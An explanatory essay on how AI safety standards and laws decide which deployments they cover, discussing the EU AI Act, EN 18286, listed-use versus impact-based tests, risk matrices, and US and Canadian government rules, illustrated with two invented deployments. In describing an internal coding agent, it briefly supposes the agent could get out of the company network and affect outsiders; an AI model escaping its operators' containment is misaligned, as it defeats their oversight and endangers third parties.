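# How safety standards decide which deployments they cover, and where fixed rules fall short

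## What a safety standard covers and what it requires

A safety standard is a document that sets out what a product, system or organisation must do to count as acceptably safe. Standards exist for house wiring, aircraft seats and car brakes, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Private bodies write most standards, and a standard is binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract makes it so. Firms may also follow one voluntarily, out of prudence or because their customers expect it.

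### How a standard gains legal force

EU product laws, for example, have since 1985 stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, according to a European Commission reply to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions. An essential requirement specifies the result to achieve or the hazard to address, but leaves the means open. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, follows this pattern. Its essential requirements for "high-risk" systems cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They set out what a provider must achieve but include very little detail on how to prove it.

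Harmonised standards fill that gap. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and names the legal provisions that need support. For AI, CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process that follows. National delegations prepare drafts in a controlled vocabulary, where "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An annex maps the clauses of the standard to the legal provisions they support. The national standards bodies comment and then vote. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard has legal effect only after its reference is published there.

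Once a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This effect is called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, describes it as a shift in the burden of proof to the public authority, which now has to disprove conformity. The provider must still obey the law. The Commission's request to the standards bodies limits the presumption to the requirements covered by a cited standard, or by the cited part of one.

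EN 18286:2026 is a standard on quality management systems for AI providers. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and records by which an organisation keeps its work up to a required level. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and applies from 14 October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, it is the first harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in support of the AI Act, and providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission requested the new standard because it judged that the aims and definitions of an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act.

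CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general standard ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. The draft requires a provider to assign responsibilities, keep a compliance strategy, manage data and suppliers, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents. The documentation of the management system must cover all the provider's AI systems in common, with nothing specific to any one of them. A provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to comply with the Act in how it runs its organisation. Other standards in the series cover whether a particular system is accurate enough or lets a human overrule it. The Act's main high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, after an amendment of July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act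 Readiness*.

Following the standard is voluntary. The draft lets a provider use another standard or its own solution, and gives the example of a firm that makes AI fall detectors using a method it developed internally. Such a firm must document each essential requirement that harmonised standards do not cover in its case, justify its own measures and supply objective evidence that they work. This extra work may leave a small company little real choice but to follow the standard.

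This is one reason it matters who sits on the committee. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described standardisation as private, market-driven and based on consensus. Its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without a vote. They can warn that a draft will fail review, and the Commission can refuse to cite the result, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint prompted the inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot learn whom the experts represent. The Commission department concerned had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Other interests have some part in the work. CEN-CENELEC's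 *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was still somewhat sympathetic to the complaint and asked the Commission for more transparency in November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

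The procedure is also slow. More than five years separate the founding of JTC 21 from the first citation. This is typical: Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) puts the average time for writing a European standard at about six years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average to four years and let firms rely on some intermediate results before a standard is complete. Parliament and Council have not yet agreed. Even at four years, a committee on AI has to write standards for systems that do not exist when it starts.

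### Trigger and obligation

A safety standard, together with any law that backs it, has to set a trigger and an obligation. The trigger is the condition that brings a system or use under the rules, and the part of the standard or law that sets this condition is called its coverage test. The obligation is what somebody must do once the condition is met.

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. The obligations are the essential requirements and the management system of Article 17. The criteria for coverage and the obligations are set out in different documents. EN 18286 addresses organisations that provide AI systems in any sector and does little to classify them, since the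 Act does that.

Legislators could also base a trigger on a capability that a model shows in tests, the computing power used to train it, or the number of people who use it. Some obligations are continuing duties, such as keeping logs. Others are gates, which forbid a step until somebody has met a condition. Suppose a rule required any developer whose model can find and exploit unknown software flaws to let an outside team test it before release. The capability would be the trigger and the outside test would be the obligation, and a legislator could change either without changing the other.

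Separating what a standard covers from what it requires helps show which part to fix after a failure. If a system that no rule covered injures people, the coverage criteria were too narrow, and stricter testing duties for the systems already covered would not have prevented the harm. If the rules did apply and the provider carried out every prescribed test, but the tests missed the fault, widening the coverage would only apply the same inadequate tests to more systems.

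What a standard covers does, however, affect what it can require. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a general AI standard cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards set the methods and the forms of evidence, and that separate profiles for medicine, transport or banking set the thresholds. If they are right, the obligations attached to a trigger that covers many kinds of use must either stay general or be split into many versions.

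### Harm, hazard, risk and purpose

A safety standard uses the same few terms to set out what it covers and what it requires, and people often use several of them interchangeably in everyday speech. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines harm as injury or damage to health, interference with a person's or group's fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. Under the draft, harm can be physical, psychological, societal or economic. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition the draft takes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to writing safety provisions into standards. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe it would be.

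Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the difference between hazard, harm and risk. If the software has learned to mark down people with gaps in their employment, that tendency is a hazard. Harm occurs when a qualified applicant loses an interview because of it. The hazard can exist for years without causing harm, for example if a recruiter reads every application regardless of its ranking. Stating the risk requires estimating how often the harm will occur and how much it matters to those affected.

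The Act also defines two terms about use. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from reasonably expected human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense need not be malicious, and it includes a tired employee relying on a tool for a job it was never meant to do.

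A system's intended purpose depends on what the provider has written down, so the wording can matter a good deal. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 generally treat intended purpose as the key criterion for deciding whether a system is high-risk, according to the summary in Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026).

The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Providers often build on the work of others. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes a chain of data suppliers, developers of base models, firms that adapt those models, and deployers, and argues that one function of standards is to clarify who handles what. Deployment means putting a system to use in a particular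 setting. Whether a developer's use of its own model counts is disputed, but the draft of EN 18286 gives a partial answer for EU law. Under the draft, a provider can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the Union, as when a system is developed in-house and deployed internally.

### Rules that catch too much and too little

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart used the example to show that general words have a core of settled meaning, but also borderline cases where the word's meaning is not enough to decide and someone has to make a judgement.

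Even when its wording is clear, the park rule can fail to serve its purpose. If the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and its visitors safe, keeping out an ambulance on its way to a man who has collapsed by the pond would not make visitors safer, though an ambulance is clearly a vehicle. In a reply to Hart the same year, Lon Fuller gave the example of a military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases like these, where applying it does not serve its purpose. A galloping horse endangers walkers at least as much as a moped does, but nobody would call it a vehicle. A rule that misses such cases is under-inclusive, and the same rule can easily have both faults.

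Coverage tests for AI have the same problem. Read literally, a rule for "software used in recruitment" would cover a program that only converts applications into a common file format, while a rule for "products sold for recruitment" would not cover a manager's use of an ordinary chatbot to pick the best three of ten applications. Drafters can add exceptions or tell officials to consider the rule's purpose, but each of these changes makes it harder for providers to know in advance whether the rule applies to them.

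### Two invented deployments

Two cases will serve to compare the different ways of drawing the line. Both are invented.

In deployment A, a hospital buys a general-purpose AI assistant to draft letters to patients and their doctors, which it does well. After some months, the booking staff, who have a long waiting list and little time, begin to paste in referral letters and ask which patients should come first. The answers look sensible, and the department soon works through its list in the assistant's order. The software has not changed, nobody at the hospital decided to buy a system for ranking patients, and nobody has tested the assistant for that use. If it regularly ranks a certain kind of urgent case too low, some patients will be treated too late.

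In deployment B, an AI developer builds a capable coding agent, a system that writes and runs software for long stretches with little supervision. The company does not sell the agent or offer it to the public. Only its own engineers use it, and only inside the company's network, where the agent can read and change the company's code and start jobs on its computers. A serious error could still damage the systems that the company's other products depend on, and an agent that got out of the network could affect people outside the company.

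There are four competing views on which deployments a safety standard should cover. The first is that the standard should list the covered uses, and the second is that it should apply wherever serious impact is foreseeable. The third is that someone should approve each system for a declared operating domain, meaning the stated conditions under which it is designed to work properly. The fourth is that the standard should cover the developer and the model before any release. A standard can impose three kinds of requirements. Prescriptive requirements specify the measures to take, while performance-based requirements specify the result and let the organisation choose how to achieve it. Management-based requirements make the organisation analyse its own risks and plan and document its controls.

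## The case for listing the covered uses

A firm that plans to sell software for screening job applicants in the EU can look up recruitment in Annex III of the AI Act and learn that the high-risk requirements will probably apply. Before writing any code, it can then budget for testing and documentation or decide to build something else. If the law said only that "dangerous" AI needs testing, the firm would have to guess whether a court would consider its product dangerous, and it would probably pay lawyers for advice.

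A list also saves officials work. An inspector has to establish what a system is for, which she can often do from the manual and sales material. Without a list, she would have to show that the system could cause serious harm, which may take technical data, outside experts and many months. A list therefore lets an authority with a small staff check more firms.

A list should also be fairer. Two firms that sell the same kind of credit-scoring tool should get the same answer, even if one has better lawyers or a more lenient inspector. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification under Annex III has a uniform effect in all member states. This assumes that people in different offices read the same entry the same way, which is an empirical question.

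### Kaplow's argument

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of settling such questions in advance with the costs of settling them afterwards. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. What Kaplow calls a standard gets its content only after people act, as when the law requires a reasonable speed and a court later decides whether a particular driver kept to it. To avoid confusion with the technical standards that CEN and CENELEC write, we can call Kaplow's kind an "open-ended test". A list of covered uses is a rule in Kaplow's sense, even when it appears in a safety standard.

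Under either approach, somebody has to find out which conduct is dangerous enough to regulate. If lawmakers write a rule, they do this research once and everybody can use the result. Under an open-ended test, each firm has to work out for itself what the law requires, and an official or a court has to do so again whenever a case comes up. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often the question arises. A detailed rule saves work when a thousand firms would otherwise investigate the same thing separately, but drafting one is wasteful for a situation that will occur twice in ten years.

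In simplified form, a precise rule pays when

number of cases > extra drafting cost ÷ saving per case.

Suppose that a detailed list costs 1.8 million euros more to draft than an open-ended test but saves firms and officials 9,000 euros each time they decide whether the law covers a system. (Both figures are invented.) The list breaks even at 1,800,000 ÷ 9,000 = 200 cases. Society would lose 450,000 euros if there were only 150 cases and gain 16.2 million if there were 2,000.

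The most important omission from this calculation is the cost of wrong classifications. Suppose the list gets two more cases in every hundred wrong than an open-ended test would, and each mistake costs 300,000 euros on average. The extra mistakes then cost 6,000 euros per case, the net saving falls to 3,000, and the break-even point rises to 600 cases. If each mistake costs 450,000 euros, the saving disappears and the list never breaks even. Counting mistakes can also favour the list, since officials who judge case by case may misclassify more cases than the list would.

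The two kinds of mistake also fall on different people, which a single average doesn't show. When a list wrongly covers a harmless system, its provider pays for unnecessary paperwork and may pass the cost on to customers, but when it wrongly leaves out a dangerous one, the harm falls on patients or job applicants who had no part in the decision. The calculation also counts drafting as a one-off expense, although lawmakers have to revise a list from time to time. At a saving of 9,000 euros per case, a revision that costs 300,000 euros needs another 34 cases to pay for itself.

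Kaplow separates the timing of a legal command from its level of detail, two things people often confuse when they compare lists with open-ended tests. A rule can be as crude as "all software used in hiring", or it can have a page of exceptions. Some of the over- and under-inclusion that people blame on rules comes from crude drafting, and drafters can reduce it by adding detail. But a more detailed rule takes more work to write, and every firm then has to read the added detail. Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), considers both the cost of formulating a command and the costs to private parties of applying it.

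### AI in regulated products

The AI Act is a detailed rule. It has two routes to high-risk status, one based on a list of product laws in Annex I and the other on a list of uses in Annex III.

Article 6(1) deals with products and sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product regulated by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the EU laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Because Annex I lists laws rather than individual products, the reach of the AI Act changes whenever the legislature changes the scope of one of those laws.

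A component can be a safety component because of what its provider intends or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives household heating as an example. An AI system that tunes combustion in a gas appliance is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function. But it is still a safety component if the appliance is built so that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not one, because its failure would cause a cold room or a higher bill. This part of the coverage test depends more on the product's design and how it can fail than on how the provider describes it.

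The legislature narrowed and clarified this part of the Act in July 2026. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and could extend high-risk status further than the risks justified. Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The gas appliance would thus still be covered, and the heating planner would still not be. A product also no longer qualifies if it requires third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

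The same regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. For products in Section B, the Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but the product's own law sets most of the requirements. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial robot maker's obligations will therefore be in a different law, but the test for whether it has any is the same.

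### The listed uses and their exemption

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, and only those uses make a system high-risk. In education, for example, the list includes systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes or watch for cheating in tests, but not a program that draws up the school timetable.

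Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm. Meeting any one of four conditions is sufficient. The examples below come from the draft guidelines or follow them closely.

| Condition for exemption | Probably qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
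| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Under the European Commission's reading, a system that meets one of the conditions qualifies for the exemption even though some risk may remain, and the provider does not have to assess that risk further. This keeps the exemption predictable, since it is in effect another list. But the conditions should be read narrowly and in light of the general requirement that the system must not materially influence a decision, and the meaning of "materially" is open to argument. Authorities and courts will therefore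 decide some of the rule's content later, much as they do under Kaplow's open-ended tests.

The exemption never covers systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from its earlier practice. The system stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, even though its main task could qualify as detecting patterns.

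The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Before sale, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendment simplified the registration but kept both duties. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can ask for the documents, re-examine the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

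### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission had to publish guidelines on all this by 2 February 2026 (European Commission, *Article 6*), but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the legislature's change to the definition of a safety component, although its reading of "safety function" was already close to the new definition.

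The section on Annex III alone runs to almost 150 pages, which suggests how much work a precise list can take. Much of it consists of examples, but some passages settle questions that the list leaves open. A provider cannot take its system off the list by adding a human who approves each result. Human involvement may help to show that the system's task is merely procedural or preparatory, but it does not change what the system is for. A provider also cannot take a recruitment tool off the list by dividing it into modules that are each harmless on their own. The European Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work through linked actions.

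The passage on general-purpose systems probably matters most. A chatbot can screen job applicants, mark essays or assess a loan application, though its provider may never have mentioned these uses. Under the draft, if the provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system is high-risk because its intended purpose includes them. This applies especially when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A line in the terms of service does not exclude them if the provider's examples and advertising suggest otherwise. The European Commission asks for limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

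This prevents a provider from avoiding the list by staying vague, but it also burdens the many firms that sell assistants with no particular use in mind. Each would have to either meet the high-risk requirements or describe in detail what customers must not do with the product. Describing the prohibited uses is much cheaper, so many firms will presumably do that, but their customers may not respect the limits.

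### New dates and old products

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk obligations by sixteen months for listed uses (to December 2027) and by a year for regulated products (to August 2028). European Union legislators said the delay was needed because the supporting standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The amendment did not change the list of uses in Annex III. The coverage test was ready long before the means of meeting the requirements, so it had little to do with the delay. But because of the delay, no enforcement records yet exist to show whether the list makes supervision cheaper.

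The amendment also clarified that a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Because the text refers to changes in design, a change in how customers use an old product would apparently not end its grace period.

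### When a list goes out of date

The main objection to lists is that they include only the uses their drafters had in mind. New uses appear, and people repurpose old tools, often without telling anyone. A list that is accurate when the legislature adopts it may miss an important danger three years later, while firms continue to rely on it because it looks complete.

Defenders can reply that lawmakers can amend a list. The Commission must review Annex III every year, and Article 7 lets it add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that skips the full legislative procedure. Parliament and Council have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower overall protection. It has similar powers over the exemption, and must delete one of the exemption's conditions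 if concrete and reliable evidence shows that the condition lets dangerous systems through.

Under Article 7(1), a new use qualifies only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. A danger outside those areas needs new legislation, which can pass fairly quickly when politicians care enough. In July 2026, two years after adopting the Act, the legislature added AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the Act's separate list of prohibited practices. By then such systems were already in widespread use. In this case the legislature evidently thought that naming the intended use was not enough, because the ban covers both systems intended to make such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lack reasonable safeguards against doing so.

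Lawmakers can combine a list with other provisions. An exemption like Article 6(3) deals with over-inclusion. For under-inclusion, a legislature can add a residual duty, a general obligation covering whatever the list leaves out. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, for example, requires consumer products to be safe where no more specific law deals with the risk, and a recital of the AI Act calls it a safety net for AI systems that are not high-risk. Such a duty brings back some of the uncertainty the list was meant to remove, because firms must again judge what is safe enough. But the duty can be light, and firms whose products are on the list still know which rules apply to them.

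These measures work better against ageing than against drift. If firms begin to sell a new kind of risky system, officials can see it on the market and add it to the list. But when a customer gradually puts an approved tool to a different use, no new product appears and the provider's documents stay the same. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. However, someone has to notice the change, and the people best placed to notice it are often those who find the new use convenient.

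### Classifying the two deployments

Deployment A, the hospital assistant that began by drafting letters and now ranks patients, is hard to classify because much depends on how the vendor described it. If the vendor advertised a general assistant for any office task and did not exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would class it as high-risk from the day the hospital bought it. That would be true even if the booking staff had never pasted in a referral letter, because the hospital could also have used it to screen job applicants. The requirements would then have applied, but for a reason that has little to do with the danger to these patients.

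Suppose instead that the vendor clearly limited the assistant to drafting letters. It then matters whether ranking the waiting list is a listed use. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. Neither entry fits well, because the booking staff are ordering ordinary appointments for patients the hospital has already accepted. A lawyer could argue that picking out the urgent cases is a form of triage. If an authority agreed, the exemption would not help the hospital, because the assistant ranks people and evaluates their health. The hospital might also have become a provider under Article 25, even though nobody there decided to change anything.

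Software that helps decide which patients need treatment first can be a medical device, which would bring it under the product list, but EU device law also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose. If the vendor words that purpose carefully, deployment A most likely falls outside both lists. The Commission could probably add the ranking of hospital waiting lists to the list of uses by delegated act, since access to essential services is one of the eight areas. That would cover firms that sell software for such ranking. For this hospital, coverage would still depend on whether a habit among the booking staff counts as changing the software's intended purpose.

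Deployment B, the coding agent that an AI developer uses only inside its own company, is easier to classify. It is not high-risk under the Act, however much damage it could do, because writing software is not a listed use and the agent is neither a regulated product nor a component of one. A coding agent sold to the public would be classified the same way. Deployment B might be high-risk if the company ran critical digital infrastructure, such as a large cloud service, and used the agent as a safety component in operating it. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, some of which depend on the computing power used in training, but these duties apply to the model rather than to this use of it. The Commission could not easily add software development to the listed uses by delegated act, because it is not among the eight areas, so Parliament and Council would have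 to amend the Act themselves.

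## The case for covering whatever has serious foreseeable impact

In deployment A, hospital booking staff use a letter-drafting assistant to rank patients, and the software most likely falls outside both EU lists. If a patient loses her sight because her appointment came too late, the harm is the same whether the vendor sold the software for ranking patients or drafting letters. On the second view of coverage, a safety standard should therefore apply to any deployment that can foreseeably do serious harm, whatever its sector, technology or stated purpose.

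The sectors and uses on a list are only proxies for danger. An admissions tool at an evening school with room for every applicant is probably on the EU list, though its mistakes would do little harm. An impact test measures the danger directly. A vendor cannot escape it by rewording the manual, and lawmakers do not have to amend the rules when a new use appears. The test can also have several tiers, with lighter duties for deployments that might cause minor inconvenience than for those that might kill.

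Safety engineers have long taken a similar view. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what its makers intended. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings, and it can cause harm even when it fully meets its specification. The hospital's assistant produces the ranked list that staff ask for, and the danger is in how they use it. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report growing recognition that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

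An impact test has a drawback that Kaplow identified in open-ended tests, which is that every organisation has to work out for itself something a list would have settled, in this case whether its deployments are covered. Defenders of impact tests try to reduce this work by setting the procedure in advance, even though they cannot determine the answer.

### From a description to a tier

The assessor first describes who uses the system, whose cases it affects, what happens to its output and who can overrule it. She then identifies the hazards, rates how severe and how likely the resulting harm would be, and combines the two ratings into a tier. Each tier carries its own obligations, such as testing, outside review or a ban on use until somebody fixes the problem.

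Identifying hazards is easy to do badly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method safety engineers use for aircraft and other complex systems. The analyst starts from the losses to avoid and works backwards to the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, one loss is a patient harmed by delay, and the hazard is an urgent referral that sits low on the list. The analyst then turns the hazard into a constraint, for example that no urgent referral may wait longer than two weeks. A controller, such as a nurse who checks the bottom of the list every morning, has to enforce the constraint.

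The analyst next considers what would happen if the nurse's check were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short, and why that might occur. For instance, the nurse might stop checking after finding no mistakes for two months. The hospital could then add a second safeguard and repeat the analysis.

Hong and colleagues tried the method on a simple application that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. A language model did much of the listing, and analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would otherwise have missed the hazard that the application might recommend trails during dangerous conditions. They chose the example themselves and did not compare their list with later accidents, so the exercise shows that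 hazards can be listed cheaply but not that the list is complete. Some entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, matter much less than others, so the assessor has to rate them.

### A one-step change in likelihood

Khlaaf recommends building AI risk assessments on *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The current edition dates from May 2012, with a change in September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement. The standard has four categories of severity. The worst, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability. The assessor finds the risk level where the severity and the likelihood meet:

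| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Consider the hazard that the hospital's assistant regularly ranks one kind of urgent case too low. (All the figures here are invented, including the yearly frequencies.) The hospital receives 6,000 referrals a year, and one in 100 is of this kind. The assistant ranks one in ten of those too low, and one in 40 of the patients it misplaces dies or becomes permanently and totally disabled because of the delay. The expected number of such outcomes is

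6,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/40 = 0.15 a year,

or about one every seven years. If "occasional" means between once a year and once in ten years, the risk is High.

A second assessor accepts all of this except the last fraction. She expects family doctors to phone when a patient has waited too long, so she thinks only one misplaced patient in 100 would suffer such harm. Her estimate is 0.06 a year, or one every 17 years. If "remote" means between once in ten years and once in a hundred, the risk drops to Serious. If the standard forbids use at High but permits it at Serious with testing and monitoring, whether the hospital may keep using the assistant depends on a guess about how often doctors phone about delayed patients. Even ten years of records would hardly settle the matter, since the first assessor expects 1.5 cases in that time and the second expects 0.6.

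The result also depends on which patients the assessor counts. If 400 hospitals used the same assistant in the same way, the first estimate would imply 60 deaths or disabling injuries a year and the second 24. Both are "frequent" on any sensible scale, so the two assessors would agree that the risk is High. A standard that uses such a matrix has to specify whether to rate one site or all of them, and a hospital usually doesn't know what is happening at the other 399.

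### When nobody knows the likelihood

Critics can fairly object that the likelihood for a new AI system is guesswork and that the matrix only makes it look precise. Khlaaf largely concedes the point about likelihood. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical part fails, but the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, and its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Khlaaf therefore calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model that produces biased text is rated "critical" for severity and "occasional" for likelihood, a band that runs from one in 1,000 to one in ten. An assessor is more likely to pick the right band when it is that wide, but the rating is then less informative about the risk.

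A standard can assign the higher tier whenever plausible estimates fall on both sides of a boundary. The hospital would start at High, and anyone who wanted the lower tier would have to collect evidence for it. This seems reasonable where testing is possible and waiting would do little harm, but it is harder to defend where patients would lose a useful tool for a year while somebody gathers data.

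Another solution is to let severity alone decide whether the standard applies, and to consider likelihood only when choosing the safeguards. The military matrix already does this in part, since it never rates a catastrophic hazard below Medium, however improbable the hazard is. But severity alone would cover far too much. Even a program that plans the hospital's lunch menus would be covered, because it could kill someone by failing to list an allergen, so a test that ignores likelihood needs some other limit.

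### The US test for federal agencies

The US government has found such a limit for its own use of AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set out the rules for federal agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and officials usually refer to his memorandum as M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

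- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The phrase "principal basis" limits the definition by how closely the output is connected to the decision. An official can often find this out by watching how the staff work. The definition contains no estimate of probability, so the official doesn't have to predict how often the software will be wrong.

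A system can be high-impact even if a human signs off on its results. In August 2026, Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management, explained in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* how the agency interprets "principal basis". The test is where the justification for a decision comes from. If software summarises an application and points to the relevant documents, and an official reads those documents and decides from them, the summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials in practice approve whatever the software produces, the output is a principal basis, even if the written procedure requires a review. The same program can therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, and it can become high-impact when staff get busy and stop reading the documents.

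Once a use is high-impact, the agency must test it before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the AI function. But pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

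### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments also do without a probability estimate. They fill in a questionnaire instead. The May 2026 text of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions include whether the system uses personal information, whether it can explain its outputs, and how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible. The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, which determines duties such as peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the minimum number of experts for that review.

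| Level | Score | Impact | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | High | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | At least two |

A department may deduct 15 per cent from its raw risk score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of the 77), but it may deduct nothing if it earns 61. For a system with a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent, the deduction would lower the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and move the system from Level III to Level II. A system with the maximum raw score would stay at Level IV, because its score would still be 85 per cent after the deduction.

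Because the points are added together, grave consequences do not guarantee a high level. The questions on impact account for only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with full marks for impact and type of decision, but no points elsewhere, would score 60, or 36 per cent, and be placed in Level II. Real systems with grave consequences will usually score points in other areas, but the design is still odd for a scheme meant to set levels by impact.

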